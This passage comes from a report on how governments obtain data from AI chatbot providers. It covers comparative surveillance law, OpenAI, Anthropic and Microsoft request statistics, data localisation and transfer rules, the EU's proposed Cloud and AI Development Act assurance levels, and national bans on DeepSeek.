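Allied governments are the most likely to have both an interest in European customers and power over their provider, so considering only adversaries' laws is the more dangerous mistake. The British notice reportedly covered iCloud users worldwide, most of whom had no quarrel with Britain. Police in an EU country can now order a company in Ireland to hand over a domestic critic's chats, and French law lets intelligence agencies spy for economic reasons.

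Courts and legal remedies affect how hard it would be for a customer to stop a state from taking their data, but not whether the state is interested in that customer. A Chinese exile has reason to avoid a Chinese provider on both counts. A Brussels official negotiating fishing quotas with France may have more reason to worry about a French provider than a Chinese one, even though France has far better courts.

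The table gives short answers to the five questions for each state, including the United States.

| State and power | Who can it compel? | Whose data? | Who authorises it? | Is it secret? | What remedy is there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, police | Companies that carry, store or process data | Anyone's | A judge, for content | If a judge orders it | The provider can contest the order |
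| United States, Section 702 | The same companies and some others | Foreigners abroad | A court approves the rules, and agencies choose targets | Yes | The provider can go to a secret court, and some foreigners can complain |
| China | Any organisation or citizen | Anyone's | The agencies themselves | Yes | A complaint to the agency or its superiors |
| Britain | Communications companies with users in Britain | Anyone's | Usually a minister, with a judge's approval | Yes | A complaint to a special tribunal |
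| EU, e-Evidence | Communication and storage services offered in the EU | Anyone's, in criminal cases | A judge, for content | Authorities can delay or omit notice | A challenge in the country that issued the order |
| France, foreign intelligence | Telecoms companies | People communicating to or from abroad | The prime minister, after a commission's opinion | Yes | A commission can check and go to court |
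| Germany, foreign intelligence | Telecoms companies | Mainly foreigners abroad | The BND, with approval from a judicial council | Yes | A constitutional complaint |
| Switzerland, police | Telecoms and online communication services | Anyone's | A prosecutor, often with a court's approval | Usually until the investigation ends | An appeal once the person knows |

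## How often governments obtain data from AI providers

Many American technology companies publish reports, usually every six months, on how many government requests for user data they receive. These reports cover ordinary police requests fairly well but secret surveillance poorly.

### OpenAI's requests have grown faster than its user base

In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 13 content requests, such as search warrants for chats, and disclosed data in 10 cases. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. The number of requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

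The table also includes non-content requests and emergency requests, in which police ask for data without a court order because someone's life or safety is in danger.

| Period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 | 794 |

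Content requests rose almost sixfold in a year and then nearly doubled in the next six months. Content requests and total requests each grew about elevenfold over the 18 months.

OpenAI's user base grew much more slowly, at least over the last part of that period. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number at more than 900 million in February. In September, the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. OpenAI received roughly one content request per 11 million weekly users in late 2025 and one per 6 million in early 2026.

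In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) predicted this kind of growth. She argued that once investigators learn that a company has useful data and complies with valid orders, other agencies start requesting data too. This happened to Google with location histories, until it stopped storing them for Android users. OpenAI's next figures may also rise because they will be the first to cover months in which police could use the EU's new e-Evidence orders.

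OpenAI complied with 83% of content requests, 65% of non-content requests and one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025. Its half-yearly reports don't break the numbers down by country, so a user in Lyon cannot tell how many requests came from French police.

Anthropic's numbers are far smaller. It reported no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data in response to both. It also received 20 non-content requests and provided data in response to seven. Police asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts, possibly including some of those already counted, while they prepared formal demands. More content requests may therefore have followed.

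These numbers don't show that Claude is a safer choice than ChatGPT. Claude has far fewer private users, and two requests are too few to support a comparison.

### A warrant that began with a prompt

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, based on court records unsealed in Maine. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some of his prompts and the answers. The prompts seem to have been unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

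The agents didn't know which account was his, so they asked OpenAI to find the one that had produced that text. They wanted the user's name, address, payment details and other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that the agent relied on the Stored Communications Act in the sworn statement, which suggests the government thinks the act covers chatbots.

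This was the first such request to become public, but probably not the first made, since OpenAI had already received 13 content requests in the second half of 2024.

Lawyers call this a reverse search because investigators start with the words and look for the person. Pfefferkorn thought the Maine warrant was narrow enough, since it was very unlikely that anyone else had entered the same prompt and received the same two long answers. She worried more about a warrant for everyone who had asked about a particular subject. A similar demand to Google for everyone who searched for a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

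Abdalla (2026) raises the same concern in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative. The initiative's members include technology companies and civil society groups, and it is preparing a report on how governments obtain AI data.

Reverse searches also make request counts harder to interpret, because one request can cover many people. In 2023 the Justice Department demanded that Google identify hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google fought the warrant as "grossly overbroad". The public learned of the dispute only in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

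OpenAI's figures for late 2025 show no sign of anything on that scale. The 62 content requests that led to disclosure covered 84 accounts, an average of fewer than 1.4 accounts per request.

### How often American police obtain data stored abroad

The CLOUD Act worries European buyers because providers may have to give American police data stored in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report how often they hand over such data. Microsoft does, but its figures cover all its cloud services, including email and file storage, not just AI.

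In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 requests from police around the world for data belonging to enterprise customers, which generally means organisations with more than 50 paid users. It had to disclose content in 45 cases, 31 of them to American law enforcement. Only three of the customers in those 31 cases were non-American organisations with data stored outside the United States. One of the three was in the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Switzerland and Norway.

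Microsoft did not disclose any content that a business, public body or school kept on Azure, the platform where companies run AI models, in response to any of the 190 requests. This is good evidence that American police don't routinely obtain European companies' data from Microsoft. A German manufacturer that mainly fears losing control of its data in an American criminal investigation could reasonably consider that risk remote.

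The figure of three excludes intelligence agencies' demands, which Microsoft reports separately. It may also exclude small organisations, such as a law firm with 20 employees, which could fall below the 50-user threshold.

Private users are more exposed. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists 27,412 requests for consumer data worldwide in the same six months, and Microsoft disclosed content in response to about 1,400 of them. American police served 115 warrants for consumer content stored outside the United States. Microsoft doesn't say how many of those warrants succeeded or how many targeted foreigners, and some may have concerned Americans whose data was stored abroad.

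British authorities seem to seek data from Microsoft across borders more often than American police do, judging by those 115 warrants. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received between 500 and 999 British orders for content under the agreement that lets Britain go directly to American companies. British law prevents Microsoft from giving an exact number. The periods differ, but the comparison supports the earlier point that a customer's own government is often the most likely to want their data, since the British orders probably concerned mostly people in Britain.

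### Reports that companies send without a request

A chatbot company can also report its users to the authorities on its own initiative. These reports outnumber government requests and aren't included in the counts of those requests.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence, more than the 146 content requests it received in the previous six months. Its stated policy is to contact the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company didn't disclose which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those details.

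A case in Brazil shows how a referral can cross borders. OpenAI passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

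The Brazilian police didn't need to send OpenAI an order, or even know that the man used ChatGPT. So if someone picks a foreign provider to keep chats away from local police, the provider's reporting policy matters as well as its country's laws.

Reports of child sexual abuse are far more numerous. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 and Anthropic sent 15,079 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that reviews them and passes them to police. OpenAI explains that a company may send several reports about the same person or image, so the number of reports is not the number of users reported. A report may contain the material itself and information about whoever uploaded it.

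### National security figures come in ranges

Companies are allowed to publish the number of national security demands they receive only as a range. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic publishes these figures once a year after a one-year delay, so its range of 0–99 covers all of 2024.

A range that starts at zero doesn't show whether a company has received any demands. Some companies avoid this ambiguity. Automattic, the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com, lists "None" for every recent six-month period on its *National Security* page. A company that reports a range hasn't necessarily received a demand, since it may just be using the standard format.

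American agencies used national security demands to obtain data from at most 249 OpenAI accounts in those six months. Microsoft's range for the first half of 2025 was 33,500 to 33,999 accounts, counting only orders for content under FISA. One person can have several accounts, so the number of people was probably lower. Even so, email and file storage seem to have been much more important to American intelligence than ChatGPT was.

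That could change as people move more of their work into chatbots. The OpenAI figure also doesn't include demands sent to a cloud company that runs OpenAI's models.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), estimates that Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20% from 291,824 in 2024. A target can be a person, a group or a foreign government, and may use several accounts. The total covers every kind of provider, and ODNI doesn't give a separate number for AI companies.

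One possible reason for the increase is that in April 2025 the FISA court approved a new use of Section 702, against the international drug trade. But the number of targets had also grown in earlier years, and ODNI attributes changes to many factors, some of them secret.

By comparison, agencies had 606 targets in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause for each one. Section 702 had more than 570 times as many targets.

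### What the published figures leave out

Providers' figures can't include interception, so a company could truthfully report no requests in a year when an intelligence agency was copying its traffic. ODNI's statistics don't fill this gap, because they cover FISA and national security letters but not the number of people under surveillance through Executive Order 12333.

A company can usually count police orders that come with a gag in its published totals, but outsiders can't check whether those orders were reasonable. Cloudflare, the American company that handles connections to Mistral's chat site, reports that in the second half of 2025, gags accompanied 65% of the American criminal subpoenas it received and 90% of criminal court orders in its general category. Most of Cloudflare's customers run websites, so the shares may be different for chatbots.

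Cloudflare also reports that it has never received a wiretap order, which is somewhat reassuring for users of Le Chat, whose prompts Cloudflare's machines decrypt. But this doesn't rule out national security surveillance, for which Cloudflare's reported range is also 0–249.

Chinese providers seem to publish nothing comparable. DeepSeek isn't known to report how often Chinese agencies ask for its users' data, and China's secrecy rules would cover any intelligence demands. A customer comparing it with ChatGPT therefore has a low published number for ChatGPT but none for DeepSeek, whose actual number might be tiny or enormous. OpenAI's 146 content requests aren't evidence that American agencies are more intrusive, because in China the public wouldn't learn of such requests at all.

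### What a low count means for a particular customer

For an ordinary user, the chance that police will obtain their chats from the provider is very small. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 9.5 million weekly users. Even if content requests doubled every six months for another two years, there would be only about one per half-year for every 500,000 of today's users. Hackers are a greater concern for someone who uses a chatbot for things like recipes and homework.

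The low average risk across millions of users doesn't apply to a journalist with sources in a ministry or a shopkeeper already under investigation for tax fraud. Police ask for the accounts of people they are interested in, and OpenAI handed over data in most cases where police asked for content. People in that position need to know what the law allows and what the provider has kept.

The risk of being targeted by intelligence agencies also varies from person to person. If every Section 702 target were an individual, roughly one in 22,000 people outside the United States would be a target. The risk is much lower for a retired teacher in Porto and higher for a Brussels trade official or an engineer at an arms company. Agencies can also collect messages from people who write to a target, even if they have no interest in those people.

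## Rules on where data must stay and who may supply the state

Governments also choose AI providers by jurisdiction, both for their own ministries and, through legislation, for the people and firms they govern. A storage rule requires companies to keep certain data inside the country, while a transfer rule allows data to leave only under certain conditions. A supplier rule requires public bodies to buy only from companies that no foreign state controls. An American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt could satisfy a German storage rule and still fail a strict supplier rule.

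### Storage rules in China and Russia

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to store in China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. A 2021 privacy law extended this duty to companies that handle large amounts of personal information.

The data can still leave China if the government agrees. Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a security assessment before it exports ordinary personal details of a million or more people in a year, or sensitive details, such as health information, of 10,000 or more. A company that exports only ordinary details of fewer than 100,000 people is generally exempt. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission.

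Russia's rule covers more companies. Since September 2015, anyone who collects Russian citizens' personal data has had to keep it in databases in Russia. Russia blocked LinkedIn in November 2016 for not complying. Since July 2025, companies also may not record the data in a foreign database first.

Another Russian law, from 2016, requires messaging services to keep users' messages for up to six months and give them to the security services on demand, along with whatever is needed to decrypt them. In 2024, in a case brought by a Telegram user, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that these requirements violated the right to privacy. Russia had already left the European human rights system, so the ruling gave Russian users little practical help.

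### Conditions on sending Europeans' data abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU, but it doesn't require companies to store the data in the EU. The easiest way to meet the transfer rules is to rely on an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, a company can use standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the Commission in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. The company also has to check whether the recipient's government could force the recipient to break that promise.

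Under EU law, letting staff abroad open a file counts as transferring it, even if the file never leaves its server. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data stored in other countries and TikTok hadn't shown that the data was safe from Chinese surveillance law. TikTok said it would appeal. The same rules apply to an AI company whose engineers in Beijing or California can read chats stored in Dublin.

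### When a foreign court orders a transfer

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order for personal data from a foreign court or agency can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

Suppose an American judge issues a warrant for a Lyon shopkeeper's chats, which an American company's Irish subsidiary stores in Dublin. Under EU law, the subsidiary needs a legal basis for disclosing the chats and a separate ground for transferring them, and the warrant alone is not enough. In 2019 the EU's data protection authorities advised that, without a treaty, a CLOUD Act warrant would rarely meet these conditions except in cases such as a threat to someone's life.

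Article 48 doesn't cancel the warrant, however. The American parent can face penalties in the United States if it refuses and a GDPR fine if it complies. American judges often order disclosure despite such conflicts. Article 48 gives a provider an argument to make in court and a reason to insist on official channels, but it doesn't guarantee that the chats stay in Dublin.

The GDPR protects only personal data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data, such as a Munich chemicals firm's formulas.

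### The agreement with the United States

The EU has approved transfers of personal data to American companies three times, and its top court has struck down the approval twice. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the original complaint, against Facebook, after Edward Snowden's leaks. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the first arrangement, Safe Harbour. In 2020 it struck down the second, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance went further than was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it.

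The 2020 judgment left standard contractual clauses valid but required companies to stop using them where local law made them ineffective. Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion in 2023 for relying on such clauses to send data to America.

The current arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to the US is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, which rests on the surveillance limits and complaints procedure in Executive Order 14086. The framework covers only American companies that sign up to its privacy principles. Sending personal data to these companies is lawful under the framework, but it gives them no right to refuse an order from American authorities.

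Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the American review court was not independent and that agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. It found that the review court's independence had enough guarantees, and held that reviewing bulk collection afterwards could be enough.

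The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, so it didn't consider President Trump's removal, in January 2025, of three members of the oversight board meant to check how the complaints procedure works. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, but appeals there are limited to points of law. In a new case that started in a national court, as both of Schrems's did, judges could consider later events.

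The appeal over this framework was still pending in July 2026, according to Chavez, so websites that said the EU's courts had already struck it down as well were wrong at that point. A business that relies on the framework should check whether the Court of Justice has ruled since. If the court strikes the framework down, the business will probably have to use standard contractual clauses instead, which could face the same objections to American surveillance.

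### Transfer rules in India and the United States

India's data protection act of 2023 lets companies send personal data to any country that the government hasn't restricted. Rules published in November 2025 allow the government to set conditions on making that data available to a foreign state or to bodies under its control. An American chatbot company could therefore receive an American order to disclose a user's chats when an Indian rule forbids it.

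The government can also require the most important data-handling companies to keep specified personal data in India. Under the 2025 rules, most duties start in May 2027. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to keep payment data only in India.

The United States also restricts transfers, though only to a few countries, including China and Russia. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, covers sensitive data in bulk, meaning health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans or genetic data on more than 100. American firms may not sell such data to Chinese companies. But a chain of clinics may use a Chinese company's chatbot for its patients' records if it first meets federal security requirements designed to keep the company from getting usable data.

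The American rule is based on the worry that a company's home government can make it hand over the data it holds. Europeans have the same worry about American providers. The rule protects only data held in bulk, so it doesn't stop an American from typing their own symptoms into DeepSeek.

### Does keeping data at home reduce surveillance?

Storage rules can make it harder for a foreign state to get data if the company holding it has no ties to that state. American police who want records from a purely German company's servers in Munich normally have to ask the German authorities, who can refuse. Storage rules give less protection against interception, which American law restricts less abroad than at home.

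A rule that data must be stored locally gives very little protection from foreign governments if a foreign company owns the servers. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

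Storage rules can also make access easier for the state that imposes them. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data, along with the encryption keys, to China, where the servers are run by a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. Chinese authorities no longer had to go through American courts. The New York Times reported in 2021 that in the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect, Apple had not given them the contents of any iCloud account and had challenged 42 requests. In the following three years it provided contents in nine cases and challenged three requests.

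Nine cases is a small number, and Apple didn't say how many accounts they covered. Still, this is unusually direct evidence, because it covers the same company and government before and after a localisation law. In a 2015 article, *Data Nationalism*, the law professors Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê had warned that localisation would make it easier for governments to spy on their own citizens and do little to stop foreign spying.

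Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can measure the overall effect of data storage rules, because most foreign surveillance is secret. But the evidence suggests that these rules serve governments better than citizens, who may have reason to fear their own police.

### Buying from companies without foreign owners

Because a storage rule doesn't stop a foreign parent company from retrieving data, some European governments also look at who owns the provider. France's cybersecurity agency awards its SecNumCloud certificate to cloud services that meet its security requirements, which since 2022 have included protection from non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% individually or 39% together. A 2024 French law requires state bodies to protect especially sensitive data from foreign authorities when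 they use a private provider's cloud service.

A certified service can use American technology. S3NS, the Google-Thales venture, obtained the certificate in December 2025. Thales controls the company and runs the service, so Google shouldn't be able to hand over customers' files under an American order. But S3NS depends on Google's software, and a ban on updates from America could eventually damage the service.

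The European Commission also accepted this arrangement when it awarded its sovereign cloud contracts in April 2026. It assessed bidders under its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which drew partly on French and German policy. The Commission gave each bidder an assurance level for each of several sovereignty objectives, based on the bidder's answers, evidence and public documentation.

### The four levels in the proposed EU law

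The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would make such requirements binding on public bodies throughout the EU and sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". It mainly covers cloud computing, but a chatbot that a ministry uses over the internet would probably count as a cloud service.

The table gives the main criteria from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

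| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company, with servers and customer data in the EU | The provider assesses itself, and a national authority usually reviews the evidence | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and technical support in the EU, and proof that a foreign owner or state cannot get the data or disrupt the service | An independent auditor and a national authority | Possibly |
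| 3 | No foreign control, and staff who are EU citizens | The same | Only if the Commission first approves the United States |
| 4 | No foreign control of the company or its software, with no exception for approved countries | The same | No |

An American company could reach level 1 through a European subsidiary with a data centre in Frankfurt. Customer data would have to stay in the EU unless the public body asked otherwise, but level 1 does not require the provider to be able to resist an American warrant.

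A Chinese-owned provider would probably fail even level 1. A foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its owner's country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning of them. A state could use that information to break into customers' systems.

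Level 2 is the hardest to judge. A foreign-owned provider must show that legal, technical and organisational measures have "prevented" foreign access to customer data and foreign disruption of the service. It must also show that its owner's government can't make it apply sanctions that EU or national law doesn't recognise.

If auditors read these words literally, an American-owned company is unlikely to pass. Encryption might stop its parent from reading stored files, but an AI model normally needs readable text. Chavez also says that no contract or technical design can prevent a cut-off, because an American sanctions order overrides any promise to the customer. If auditors accept measures that make interference difficult, the large American companies could qualify with their "sovereign" clouds. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a critical study for the think tank Open Future,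 Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026) expect level 2 to allow this.

Level 3 bans foreign control, but the Commission could make an exception for a whole country. The country would have to meet six conditions:

- It has an adequacy decision under the GDPR.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on lawful access to non-personal data.
- It can't force the provider to disrupt its service, or to apply sanctions that European law doesn't recognise.
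- It doesn't prevent the provider from supplying the latest technology.
- Its market is open to European cloud companies.
- It gives European-controlled companies equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would fail under present law. Its withdrawal of two Anthropic models from foreigners in June is hard to reconcile with the third and fourth conditions. It meets the first condition only because of the Data Privacy Framework, so it would fail that one too if Latombe won. Even if the Commission approved the country, each American provider would have to show that it had prevented foreign access and disruption.

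A European provider can fail too. The level 3 ban on foreign control also covers direct subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information, so Mistral might have to stop using Google Cloud before it could sell Le Chat at that level. S3NS might reach level 3 if auditors agreed that Google didn't control it, but it would fail level 4 because Google controls the development of its software.

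### What public bodies would have to buy

The proposed law would require each member state to assess its public services within a year and identify those that help preserve public order. These could include parts of the health and energy sectors as well as defence, policing and the courts. Public bodies would need a service at level 2, 3 or 4 for that work, and the member state would choose the level. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate. A body that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so.

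All other public bodies would need only level 1. Warso and Irion estimate that these make up about 70% of public sector activities, and conclude that the law is more likely to preserve Europe's dependence on American companies than to reduce it. A city's parks department could keep using an American chatbot hosted in a European data centre, and so could many offices that hold far more personal information.

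At every level, a public body could buy an unapproved service if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The first exception could matter a great deal for AI. If the best models were available only from American companies, a ministry might argue that no European model was a reasonable substitute.

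Buyers would also have to give some credit to bidders that use European technology or strengthen European supply chains. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the draft suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this. That could decide a close contest but wouldn't make up for a much weaker product.

Private companies would have no new duty at first. Those in critical sectors could assess their own cloud services voluntarily, and the Commission could later make the assessments compulsory.

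It is less clear whether patients' or citizens' data would be kept out of AI training. From level 2 upwards, foreign companies could not train AI systems on data generated by the use of a service. Warso and Irion point out that this restriction doesn't expressly cover everything a customer uploads, or stop a provider from training its own models on customer data inside the EU.

### Progress towards a law

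None of this is in force. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary says Parliament must decide on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In early September the proposal was still in a preparatory phase with no adoption date, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's draft cloud rule would put vendor ownership in the audit file*.

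By November the proposal had reached the parliamentary report stage. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) described the report as intended to reduce dependence on foreign cloud and AI services. Members of Parliament wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). On 18 November EPRS, Parliament's research service, still described the law as a proposal in *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

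The levels could change before then. The research service found support among several European organisations, while most critics came from outside the EU and considered the proposal discriminatory. One of these critics is CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. It warned of a fragmented market in its statement *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). The cloud industry group CISPE wants stricter rules. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), it praises the definitions at level 3 and above but says providers could use subcontractors to get around them.

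### Would ownership rules work?

The Commission argues that a provider under American control has to obey American orders, whatever its contracts promise customers and wherever it stores their data, so a public body that can't accept that risk needs one that isn't under American control. The Commission says the Data Privacy Framework doesn't change this, because it covers data transfers, not dependence on foreign companies.

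Chavez, who used to run public policy for Google Cloud, accepts that ownership rules are one of the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation. But he considers them incomplete because the US government could still cut off the American technology inside a European-owned service. He also thinks the rules might do harm if Europe fell behind while spending years and billions of euros on replacements. He would prefer a US law that lets the government use its powers over allies only in narrow circumstances and after giving notice.

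He is right about cut-offs, at least below level 4. The draft does require providers at levels 2 and 3 to block remote features that could disable their software, and to have a plan for replacing foreign components. But it does not cover hardware, so even a level 4 service could depend on American chips.

Ownership rules offer more protection against demands for data. If a European provider has no American parent, no company in the United States can simply order it to hand over the files. Some risk remains if the European company does business abroad. From level 2 upwards, the draft requires a European parent to separate itself from its foreign subsidiaries, but that may not satisfy a foreign court, as OVHcloud found in Canada.

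Ownership rules also do not protect against governments inside the EU. A German ministry could choose a French provider at level 4 and still be exposed to French economic intelligence.

Chavez's alternative would probably require the EU to soften its conditions too. He thinks American commitments could give the Commission grounds to approve the United States for level 3, but the draft requires a country to have no powers to make a provider disrupt its service, and it makes no exception for powers the country promises to use sparingly. The law he proposes would keep some of those powers.

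The draft's audit questions can already help private customers because they apply to any supplier. Auditors would identify everyone who holds at least 5% of the provider's capital or votes, and everyone who can make or block its strategic decisions. ComplexDiscovery suggests that customers ask the same questions now and add a contract term requiring them to review the arrangement if control of the provider changes. Otherwise a firm could choose an AI company because it is European-owned and not notice when an American investor takes control of it.

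## Bans on foreign chatbots

Many governments have banned DeepSeek by name, a simpler approach than the EU's proposed assurance levels, which would apply the same tests to every foreign supplier. Some bans cover only officials' work devices, while others cover all public bodies, app stores or a whole population. A ban on the app may not stop a firm from running the same model on its own hardware.

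### What DeepSeek tells its users

DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. It keeps their prompts for as long as they have an account, although they can delete their chat history. It may train its models on what they type and share their data with other companies in its group and with public authorities.

Many of DeepSeek's terms are similar to those of American providers. The main difference is that DeepSeek answers to Chinese authorities, which no independent court restrains. Christakis adds in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that DeepSeek gives Europeans no option to keep their data outside China and hasn't explained when Chinese agencies might see it.

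China's foreign ministry responded to these worries by promising that the government would never ask AI companies to collect or store user information illegally, according to Wccftech. The promise doesn't rule out the many demands that Chinese law allows.

DeepSeek has also exposed chats by accident. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million lines of records, including chat histories.

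### The main measures against DeepSeek

| Place | Date | What the measure covers | Main ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek's use of data from anyone in Italy | Data protection | In force a year later |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Government departments | National security | No reported end by January 2026 |
| Australia | February 2025 | All government devices | National security | No reported end by January 2026 |
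| South Korea | February 2025 | Computers in the foreign, trade and defence ministries | Information leaks | The trade ministry called its block temporary |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | New downloads of the app | Data protection | Ended on 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | A request that Apple and Google remove the app | Data protection | Both companies declined |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | All public administration | Data security | No reported end by January 2026 |
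| United States | December 2025 | Defence Department systems and contractors' work for it | National security | In force, with waivers |
| United States | 24 July 2026 | Civilian agencies' purchases and systems | Supply chain security | In force, with exceptions |

The Australian, Taiwanese and Czech entries rely mainly on a Reuters list of national measures that Insurance Journal republished.

### South Korea's suspension ended after ten weeks

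DeepSeek entered the South Korean market in January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes how the country's privacy regulator emailed the company to ask what it did with users' data. DeepSeek removed its app from Korean stores on 15 February at the regulator's request. People who already had the app could keep using it, and *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* (Nover) notes that the website still worked.

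The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, is an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and received users' full prompts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek called the transfers necessary for security and for improving the service. The regulator replied that neither purpose required sending full prompts.

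DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. It also published a Korean privacy policy, appointed a local representative, let users opt out of training and accepted an instruction to delete the data it had already passed on. The app returned to stores on 28 April.

These changes satisfied the regulator, but DeepSeek still stores its users' data in China. They therefore do little to protect Korean users from surveillance by Chinese agencies, except that fewer companies now receive their prompts.

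### Italy's ban has lasted much longer

Italy's data protection authority sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had removed its app from Italian stores, had no plans to enter the Italian market and wasn't subject to the GDPR. The authority found that Italians could still use the website, and on 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing their data. Its objections included a privacy policy available only in English, an unclear legal basis for using the data and inadequate security for data stored in China.

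Italy had earlier banned ChatGPT, in March 2023, but the authority lifted that ban within weeks, after OpenAI gave users clearer information and a way to opt out of training. Since Italy banned DeepSeek, the company has added European terms to its privacy policy and, after pressure from Greece's regulator, appointed an EU representative in May 2025, but the ban was still in force in January 2026.

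Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea partly because it had more to fear there. The Korean regulator had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

### Berlin asked Apple and Google to act

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to follow EU rules or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, and the commissioner had no quick way to force a company in China to comply. The commissioner then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law requires platforms to consider such reports but not to agree with them, and both companies left the app in their stores.

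The commissioner's legal argument was also open to challenge because it relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data abroad. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities treats data that users send straight to a foreign company as direct collection, not a transfer. Christakis concludes that regulators would do better to rely on the GDPR's other duties, such as keeping data secure, which apply to DeepSeek wherever it stores the data.

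### A company can't easily cure a security ban

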